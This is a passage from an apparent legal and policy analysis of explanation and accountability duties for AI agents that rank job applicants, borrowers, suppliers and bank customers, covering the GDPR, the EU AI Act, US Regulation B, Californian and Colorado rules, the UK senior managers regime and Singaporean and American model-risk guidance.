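The Court wrote only that the national court "could" accept a counterfactual explanation for this sort of profiling, and it separately required that people be able to understand which of their data the company had used. A company that sends only one counterfactual sentence therefore risks explaining too little.

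A true counterfactual can also hide the procedure the agent used. If the agent picks the first application on a list sorted by experience, "With three more years of experience, you would have got the interview" is correct but misdescribes that procedure. A manufacturer that knew about the sorting and left it out would find it hard to argue that it had met the Court's standard.

### Secrets, and data about other people

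Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law doesn't allow such a general rule. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

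CK therefore didn't win automatic access to the formula, but the company can no longer make the final decision on its own claim of secrecy. This creates a practical problem for a company that rents an agent, because the vendor may keep the agent's standing instructions confidential, and the company can't give an authority a document it has never seen. It would need a contract that obliges the vendor to supply the instructions.

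The same procedure applies when the explanation contains other people's personal data, which affects rankings more than credit scores. CK's score could be explained without naming another customer, but the manufacturer's applicant may score 75 and lose because somebody else scored 78. To explain why the other applicant came first, the company would have to describe that person's career. It can usually avoid this by giving the score that would have been enough, but with only two finalists, even that score reveals a good deal about the winner.

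The GDPR gives an applicant a good chance of learning how the company treated their own application, but a weaker chance of a full explanation of why it preferred someone else. An authority or court could look at both applications and decide what to disclose, but few applicants will file a complaint or sue over one job.

Checking the facts is easier. If the agent misread a date, the applicant can ask for a copy of their data under another part of Article 15 and have the mistake corrected. The Court pointed out that this right doesn't depend on the explanation of the logic.

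### Whether a person made the decision

All this applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company often can't avoid the duty by having a manager approve each ranking, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry. Lawyers have long accepted that adding a person doesn't always make a decision human. That person needs the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. Even a manager with that authority would have little time to use it when approving 200 rankings a day.

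The Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. This is why a firm like Dun & Bradstreet can owe an explanation when a phone company refuses a customer. By the same reasoning, a vendor that ranks job applicants might owe one too, although it could more easily argue that the employer made the decision.

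According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, a common view was that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply if a person truly reviewed each case, even if that person tended to trust the machine too much. On that view, an applicant could lose because of automation bias and have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. A company also had an incentive to describe its human review as thorough, since that reduced what it had to explain.

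### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation of decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations. The European Commission's *Article 86*, part of an online edition of the Act, gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. A person can use the right if a deployer based a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

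The list in Annex III includes systems that sort job applications, evaluate workers, assign tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, assess individuals' creditworthiness, and set prices for life and health insurance. Article 86 excludes one group on the list, the safety components of critical infrastructure. Software that ranks industrial suppliers isn't on the list.

The request goes to the deployer, which in this example is the manufacturer. The developer of the language model and the vendor of the agent don't have to reply to the applicant. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in reaching the decision and the decision's main elements.

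The manufacturer might explain the system's role by telling the applicant that the agent ranked 140 applications and the personnel manager read the top ten. It might give the criteria, the applicant's rank and the manager's reasons as the main elements of the decision. Read narrowly, the entitlement requires the manufacturer to be honest about who did what, but not to find out why the model put one application above another.

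That narrow reading works for the applicant in eighth place, whose application the manager read and turned down, but not for the applicant in sixtieth place, whose application nobody read. In that case the agent's ranking was the decision, so the manufacturer can't explain the main elements of the decision without explaining the ranking. The sixtieth applicant may also have the stronger right under the GDPR, because no person took part.

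How much the agent must have contributed to a decision is debatable. Article 86 refers to decisions "on the basis of" the output, while the preamble refers to those based mainly on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Parliament must have meant to cover more than the GDPR already did, and they include any use that could by its nature materially influence the result. They also consider an exemption for listed systems that don't materially influence decisions. Article 86 doesn't apply if the system is exempt as supplied by its provider, but a deployer can't avoid it by claiming to have used a high-risk system in only a minor way.

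Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply whenever the GDPR's explanation is available. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) also argues that both explanations should meet the same standard, because the Court defined the GDPR right by its purpose. On that view, the explanation must include enough to show whether the deployer broke the Act, for example by failing to supervise the system, so that the person can complain to the authorities. BEUC also wants companies to explain without being asked and to give reasons when they refuse. BEUC is a campaigning body, and it addressed these proposals to the Commission for future guidelines. The argument about purpose is persuasive, but a company can reasonably reply that Parliament worded Article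 86 differently from the GDPR, referring to the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### When Article 86 takes effect

The starting date is hard to establish. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Article 113 lists exceptions. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces that list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026, revised it. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the duties of providers and deployers, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

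Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions mentions it. On the plain wording, people have had this right since 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry gave that date in a consumer manual before the amendment (Sozialministerium, 2025). The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment leaves unchanged the dates of obligations it doesn't address. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists only Sections 1 to 3 as postponed for high-risk systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the new date for the high-risk requirements and has no separate entry for Article 86.

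But the right in Article 86 covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 6(2), the provision in Section 1 of Chapter III that makes Annex III systems high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027. Someone could argue that the right applies sooner, because Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and the list already exists.

Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle. It covers high-risk systems that went on the market or into service before Chapter III applies. The Regulation binds operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The paragraph makes an exception for prohibited practices but not for Article 86. Any agent that rejects an applicant in October 2026 is already in service, so this rule covers it.

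On the most convincing reading, therefore, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 but gives people almost nothing to enforce against private companies before 2 December 2027. This is an inference from the text, and a court could decide otherwise.

Even after December 2027, the rule wouldn't cover an older system unless its design had changed significantly or it was intended for use by public authorities. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Few agents stay unchanged for long because vendors keep replacing the underlying models, so a rejected applicant's right to an explanation under the rule could depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change. The GDPR right already applies, and an employer that prepares for it will have most of what it needs to comply with the newer rule.

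### Sellers and couriers

Two other EU laws deal with rankings and assigned work more directly. The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 protects businesses that sell to consumers through online marketplaces. Under Article 5, a marketplace must state in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. If sellers can pay for a better position, it must explain how. It doesn't have to disclose its algorithms.

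Suppose the manufacturer sells spare parts on such a marketplace. Before it lists anything, it can learn that delivery speed counts for more than customer reviews. But it can't use Article 5 to find out why its pump fell from second place to ninth last Tuesday, because the duty covers only the criteria that apply to everybody.

The regulation defines ranking without regard to the technology, so it also covers a marketplace that ranks products with a language model. Using a model makes the parameters harder to describe correctly. The shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested strongly favoured certain positions on a page, which no operator would have listed as a criterion. A marketplace that copies its parameters from the model's instructions is describing how it told the model to rank, and would need to test the model to find out what actually affects the ranking.

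In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, largely because newer laws on digital services and markets overlap with it. Sellers who want to rely on Article 5 should check the proposal's status.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires digital labour platforms to tell the people who find work through them, such as food couriers, which kinds of decisions automated systems make or support, which main parameters those systems consider, and how important each one is. Platforms must also explain how a worker's own data or behaviour influences the decisions. A courier should be able to find out, for instance, whether refusing jobs one evening affects the next day's offers.

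The directive adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions, including those that a system supported but did not make. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. Of the EU rules described here, the directive comes closest to covering a worker's whole question, because it requires platforms to give both the criteria and the reasons for the result.

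EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive doesn't normally give a worker rights against a private company by itself, so a courier in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait. The directive also applies only to digital labour platforms. If the manufacturer's agent ranks tasks for the manufacturer's own maintenance staff, those workers have to rely on the GDPR, Article 86 or national employment law.

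### The reasons an American lender must give

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but it has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

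For lenders that use a points system, the commentary accepts more than one way of finding the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a refused applicant has 50 points:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 18 | 20 | 30 |
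| Income | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| Existing debts | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | 71 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, this applicant is furthest behind on time in current job (8 points) and income (4). Compared with all applicants, they are furthest behind on payment history (12) and time in current job (6). If the lender gives two reasons, the letter will list time in current job either way, along with income under the first comparison or payment history under the second. The choice of baseline changes a feature attribution in the same way, and here the regulator leaves that choice to the lender.

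The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have been enough. It can write "time in current job" without adding that the time was too short. This applicant could gain the 8 points for time in the job and still be refused with a score of 58. CK's right is more useful here, because a European court might expect the lender to say what would have changed the result. But American borrowers have the advantage of getting reasons after every refusal, whether a person or a machine decided.

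A lender that uses a language model has no table of points to compare. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, stated in a circular that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In a second circular in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample form if the real reason was something else. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

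In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and announced that it would rely less on guidance. The requirement to give specific principal reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it binds lenders whatever the Bureau does with its circulars.

### California and Colorado

No general federal law gives a rejected job applicant the same right as a refused borrower, but some states have started to address this. The California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about jobs, contract work, loans, housing, education and health care.

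If someone asks, a business must explain the logic of the technology well enough for them to understand how it processed their personal information, and must tell them how it used the output. The business may leave out trade secrets, and unlike in the EU, it doesn't first have to show them to an authority. The rules apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in the decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager with 2.4 minutes per ranking would have trouble doing that analysis.

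Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. It applies when automated technology materially influences an important decision about a person, even if a manager signs off on the decision.

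The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, defines an adverse outcome to include a decision that denies someone selection or reduces their pay. According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, the company must then give the person a plain description of the decision and the technology's role in it, and a simple way to ask for more information about the technology and the data. The company must also explain how to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

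Describing the technology's part is easier than giving the reasons for a result. How much easier depends on the rules for these disclosures, which the state's attorney general must adopt by the day the law takes effect, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The law also voids contract terms that would shield a vendor or its customer from liability for its own discrimination, so a vendor can't use its contract to shift all the blame to the employer.

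### One ranking under seven rules

The rules differ most in what the company has to find out before it can reply:

| Rule | Who has the right | What the company must explain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to a serious, solely automated decision | Causes: the procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People subject to a serious decision based on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
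| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Businesses selling to consumers on a marketplace | Criteria: the main ranking parameters and why they matter |
| Platform Work Directive | People working through a labour platform | Criteria in advance, then reasons for individual decisions |
| US Regulation B | Refused borrowers | Causes: the specific principal reasons |
| California's rules | People subject to a significant decision with too little human involvement | The logic, and how the business used the output |
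| Colorado's law from 2027 | People with an adverse outcome that the technology materially influenced | The decision and the technology's role |

Suppose an agent that ranks job applicants always favours the first application it reads. The manufacturer could accurately describe the agent's role and publish the sensible-looking criteria in the agent's instructions without noticing this bias. Those disclosures would be inadequate only under a rule that requires the manufacturer to explain what caused the ranking.

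A duty to explain what caused a ranking may not always protect people better than a duty to describe the system's role. The duty to explain causes tempts a company to present the agent's stated reasons as the cause, and most recipients can't check them. The company can at least know what role the system played. An applicant who learns that no person read their application has a good reason to ask for a human review, even without knowing why the agent ranked it sixtieth.

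### Who has no right to ask

None of these rules entitles Supplier B to an explanation. The GDPR protects people, and B is a company. Annex III doesn't list supplier selection. The manufacturer is buying parts for itself, so it isn't a marketplace on which B sells to consumers. Regulation B covers business borrowers, so B could demand reasons from an American bank that refused it a loan, but not from a customer that chose another supplier.

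What B is entitled to be told depends on its legal form as much as on its need. If B were a one-man workshop whose owner traded under his own name, the bid would contain his personal data. He could ask what data the manufacturer held on him, and might argue that an automatic rejection affected him seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. An otherwise identical limited company could do neither.

People the agent leaves out of its results are also at a disadvantage. If an agent searches professional profiles and returns fifty names, the candidate ranked fifty-first may have lost the job at that step. Some of the rules might cover that candidate in theory, but someone who never received a rejection seldom knows there was a ranking to ask about.

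A public buyer would have to tell B much more. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, an unsuccessful bidder that submitted an admissible tender can ask for the winner's name and the "characteristics and relative advantages" of the winning tender. The buyer must reply within 15 days, though it may withhold information whose release would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests. This is a contrastive explanation in Lipton's sense, because an advantage is something that A had and B lacked. The buyer has this duty whether a person or an agent compared the bids.

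A private manufacturer can lawfully promise the same thing in its invitation to bid. It would then have to keep the bids, the final prompt and the manager's reasons from the start, and tell bidders that it may disclose the relative advantages of the winning offer. B would have a contractual right to the answer, and A would know before bidding which facts about its offer a rival might see.

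## What regulators expect of executives and boards

The manufacturer can promise to give its bidders reasons, but no authority is likely to ask its purchasing executive to prove that the agent works. Financial supervisors, however, can question bank executives about any system the bank uses, even if no customer has complained.

A refused borrower wants to know why the bank refused them, while a supervisor wants to know whether the bank tested the system, would notice if it went wrong and could stop it. A bank can satisfy one and not the other. It could accurately explain its decision to each of 500 refused applicants, yet fail to satisfy its supervisor because nobody noticed that refusals had doubled since last month's model update. Another bank might notice the same change within a day and switch the agent off without ever learning why it refused any of those people.

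### A named person for each part of the business

The UK created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers to account. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. A firm needs a regulator's approval to appoint a senior manager and must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities.

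The regime has no separate role for AI. In 2024 the FCA said that responsibility for it falls to the heads of operations and risk, in firms that have them, and to whoever runs the business area that uses the system. In Bovens's terms, the regime combines the hierarchical and individual approaches, because a senior manager has to answer, but only for their own conduct.

To penalise a senior manager, the regulator must show that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened, and that they didn't take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. A bad result alone isn't enough. If the regulator proves all three, it can fine the manager, censure them publicly or restrict what they may do, and it can also ban them from the industry.

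When deciding whether a manager took reasonable steps, the FCA considers what the manager knew or should have known at the time, without hindsight. It has no fixed list of such steps. Managers may delegate work, but they must choose a suitable person and keep checking the work.

Regulators can hold an executive responsible for overseeing technology that a supplier runs. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform. The platform failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on assurances from the main IT supplier. In 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing properly. An executive who trusts an agent vendor's assurances without checking them runs a similar risk.

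### A bank that phones the wrong customers

Suppose each week a bank has 1,000 customers behind on their loans and enough advisers to phone 100 of them. An agent reads the customers' messages and ranks the customers by how urgently they need help. About 20 of the 100 calls normally go to people who have told the bank they are seriously ill. Then the vendor updates the model, and the agent starts to favour long, detailed messages. Ill customers tend to write short ones, so the number who get a call falls to about 10 a week.

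The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including vulnerable ones. One badly ranked list might not breach the duty, but months of bad rankings could, and the FCA could then question the executive in charge of collections.

The bank could catch this problem without knowing that message length caused it. Say it counts the calls to ill customers and stops the agent in any week with 11 or fewer. If each of the 100 calls independently has a probability p of going to an ill customer, the chance of stopping the agent is

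P(X ≤ 11) = Σ C(100,k) p^k (1 − p)^(100−k), for k from 0 to 11

Before the update, p is 0.2 and the check gives a false alarm in about 1.3% of weeks, or roughly once every year and a half. After the update, p is 0.1, and the bank has a 70% chance of stopping the agent in the first week and a 91% chance of stopping it within two weeks.

An executive who ordered this check, gave someone the authority to stop the agent and had advisers phone the customers it had missed would have a good defence. An executive who saw only the total number of calls would have a weak defence, because the total stayed at 100 throughout. An executive who counted calls by age group, and so missed the effect on ill customers, is harder to judge. The FCA would have to show that a reasonable executive would also have counted calls to ill customers.

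None of this evidence helps an ill customer whom the agent ranked 101st. She can complain to the bank, but the executive's weekly figures don't include the reason she got no call.

### What Parliament and the FCA have said about AI

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, called for more help for executives in this position. Its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for doing too little about the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

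According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some in the industry object that the standard is unduly burdensome because it holds managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. This is close to the sceptic's argument that no manager can answer for an unexplained ranking. The FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect senior managers to have some understanding.

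In a speech quoted by the software vendor Aveni, Sheldon Mills, who led an FCA review of AI in retail finance, asked what reasonable steps look like when the model a firm relies on updates weekly. In his review, published in July, he considered the regime generally robust where AI supports human decisions but less clearly suited to more autonomous systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). The review did not change the regime.

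Few British financial firms say they have given agents that much autonomy. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of respondents had deployed agents but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Most of the agents recommended actions to people. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings come from 105 firms and don't represent the whole sector. "Decision support" is also a broad category. The agent in the collections example would probably qualify because advisers make the calls, yet nobody looks at the 900 customers below the cut.

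On 19 October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a set of examples of good and poor practice that contains no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that good practice includes senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, with expert help where they need it. The FCA criticised firms that had deployed AI before deciding who would deal with problems. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision.

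Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to say who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable. The collections executive could also infer from the FCA's examples that the bank should test results for vulnerable customers. But Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. An executive still can't tell whether a check with a 70% chance of catching a fault in its first week is good enough, which is roughly what the committee wanted the FCA to explain.

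### Why the older rules for models fit badly

Banks have for years followed rules on model risk, which is the risk of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examine how these rules apply to AI. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The views in it are their own and are not binding.

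Few of the rules mention explainability, but many depend on it. They require a validator, independent of the developers, to judge whether a model's design is sound. They also require developers to document the model's theory and assumptions, and boards to understand the model well enough to challenge it. A validator can ask why income earns 12 points in a points table for loans, but a deep neural network has no such points to ask about.

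The rules also require stricter checks for riskier models. A model that nobody can explain tends to get a higher risk rating, so the rules demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this "somewhat ironic".

Rented models make this worse. In an earlier UK survey, half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. Regulators disagree about how to treat such models. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate an outside model with the best information available. The United Arab Emirates' central bank considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Taken literally, this rule would stop banks from using rented language models for anything it covers.

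Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that, for critical decisions, regulators could require readable models, or several explanation methods for a model that isn't readable, with higher standards where errors do more harm. A developer who wants to use a complex model would have to show how much better it performs than a simpler one. The paper also proposes letting a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explanation standard if the model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards.

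These safeguards include continuous monitoring of the model's output and frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether it gives stable, repeatable results. The bank might also need better data controls and more human oversight. Circuit breakers would stop the model automatically in extreme situations, much as the weekly count stops the collections agent. If a fault could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank should be ready to stop using the model quickly.

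For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests allowing AI only for some types of risk or setting a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement. As a simplified example, if the standard method requires £100 million and the bank's model calculates £60 million, the Basel III floor of 72.5% means the bank must hold £72.5 million. A floor of 85% would raise that to £85 million. The floor limits the damage from a bad model but doesn't explain the model's results. The manufacturer could similarly limit the value of orders based on its agent's rankings.

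The proposal works best where someone eventually learns the right answer, such as whether a borrower repays or defaults. The collections bank never finds out how much a call would have helped the customer ranked 101st, so it would struggle to prove that its agent performs clearly better than a simple rule. Repeatability is also weak evidence for rankings, because an agent that always picks the first option listed could pass a repeatability test.

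### American guidance that leaves agents out

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance they had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is more flexible than the old guidance about models that are hard to explain. If a validator can't practically examine a model's theory, they can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model and influential enough to get it changed.

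A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional credit score but not an agent that reads and ranks the same applications. The bank has to decide for itself how to govern the agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving this to bankers. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that, as of July, the agencies planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

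The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Regulation B still requires the bank to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, whatever technology it used. An American bank that ranks loan applicants with an agent therefore has a clearer duty to the applicant than to its supervisor.

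### Singapore's rules for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is voluntary and covers every industry, so the manufacturer could use it too.

It advises organisations to limit the risks before deploying an agent. They should choose suitable tasks, considering how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it, and give the agent only the tools and data it needs. The purchasing agent could have permission to read the supplier database and draft orders, but not to send them. Each agent should have an identity, so that people can trace its actions.

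The framework treats people as responsible for what agents do and recommends dividing the duties clearly among executives, developers, users and outside vendors. An organisation should decide which actions a person must approve, such as payments or irreversible steps, and check whether this oversight works, since people may trust automated output too readily (automation bias). It should test the agent first, then introduce it gradually, keep logs and monitor what the agent does.

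The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. Unlike the American guidance, the draft covers generative AI and agents. It makes the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate them by their impact, their complexity and how heavily it relies on them. Systems with higher ratings would need stronger controls in areas such as data, fairness, human oversight, testing and model changes.

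An agent that ranks borrowers would probably get a higher risk rating than one that sorts internal emails. The institution's records would have to show what it tested and which version of the agent it used. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) doesn't prosecute institutions for departing from its guidelines, but how well they follow them can affect its assessment of their risk. Other MAS guidelines already ask financial institutions to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions.

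### The EU puts the duty on the organisation

Article 26 of the AI Act covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties apply from December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

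The legal duty falls on the organisation, even when it assigns the work to particular people. If a bank assigns an analyst to oversee an agent but doesn't let the analyst stop it, the bank has failed to comply. The bank could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The executive who made that arrangement doesn't face a personal fine under the Act.

Deployers must also keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, to the extent they control them, for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. These logs are not a full record of the decision, since they may not include what the reviewer saw. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the evidence that would explain the rejection.

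### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who answers | To whom | Evidence | Sanction | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | A named senior manager, as well as the firm | FCA or PRA | Reasonable steps, such as tests, oversight and action on problems | Fine, public censure, restrictions or a ban | Yes |
| US model-risk guidance | The bank | Federal bank regulators | Validation and monitoring, but not for generative or agentic AI | None for departing from the guidance | No |
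| Singapore's framework for agents | The organisation and the people it assigns | No particular authority | Risk assessment, limits on the agent, approvals, tests and logs | None | No |
| MAS draft guidelines | The board and senior management | MAS | Inventory, risk ratings and controls | No direct penalty, but may affect MAS's view of the institution's risk | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | National authorities | Competent overseers, monitoring and logs | Fine on the organisation | Yes |

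Only the UK regime makes a named executive personally liable to a penalty. This makes it clear who must answer, but the executive can become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, if the board refused to pay for the checks they asked for. A regulator that applies the test properly would take that refusal into account. Singapore's framework for agents doesn't create accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum judges the organisation.

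### From explaining decisions to proving control

Regulators may be giving up on explanations of individual decisions and asking for proof of control instead. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA criticised firms for focusing solely on how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let some models fall short of an explanation standard if there are safeguards, and Article 26 requires oversight and logs but not reasons for each result.

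Where regulators accept a model that nobody can fully explain, they expect more evidence of control in return. They still value explanations. The FCA's examples of good practice include controls to ensure that firms can explain their decisions, and Article 86 of the AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. The older model-risk rules already concentrated on design, validation and governance, and supervisors didn't rely on explanations of each decision. The American guidance is an exception, because it asks banks for neither explanations nor proof of control when they use agents.

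Proof of control can leave individual mistakes unexplained and hide a concentration of mistakes in one group. Suppose a bank ranks 10,000 customers and gets 138 of them badly wrong, an error rate of 1.38% against a limit of 2%. Of those mistakes, 40 affect a group of 200 customers who write in poor English, an error rate of 20%. The other 98 affect the remaining 9,800 customers, a rate of 1%. An executive who reported only the overall rate would have evidence of control but would leave out the 20% error rate in the smaller group.

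Measuring that group separately would reveal the problem, but the bank has to think of doing it. Even if the rate fell to 1%, two people in the group would still have a wrong result and no explanation. A supervisor can reasonably accept a small error rate for the whole system, since human staff make mistakes too. But the two customers haven't agreed to accept those errors, and they may have lost a loan because of them.

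One answer is to make investigating individual complaints part of the control system. MAS principles cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call for ways for customers to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. The FCA is similarly extending incident reports to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). These measures don't guarantee that anyone will find the cause, but they give the bank a reason to look. In the collections example, the weekly count could show only that ill customers were getting fewer calls. A complaint from one of them would give an engineer a specific message to lengthen and run again.
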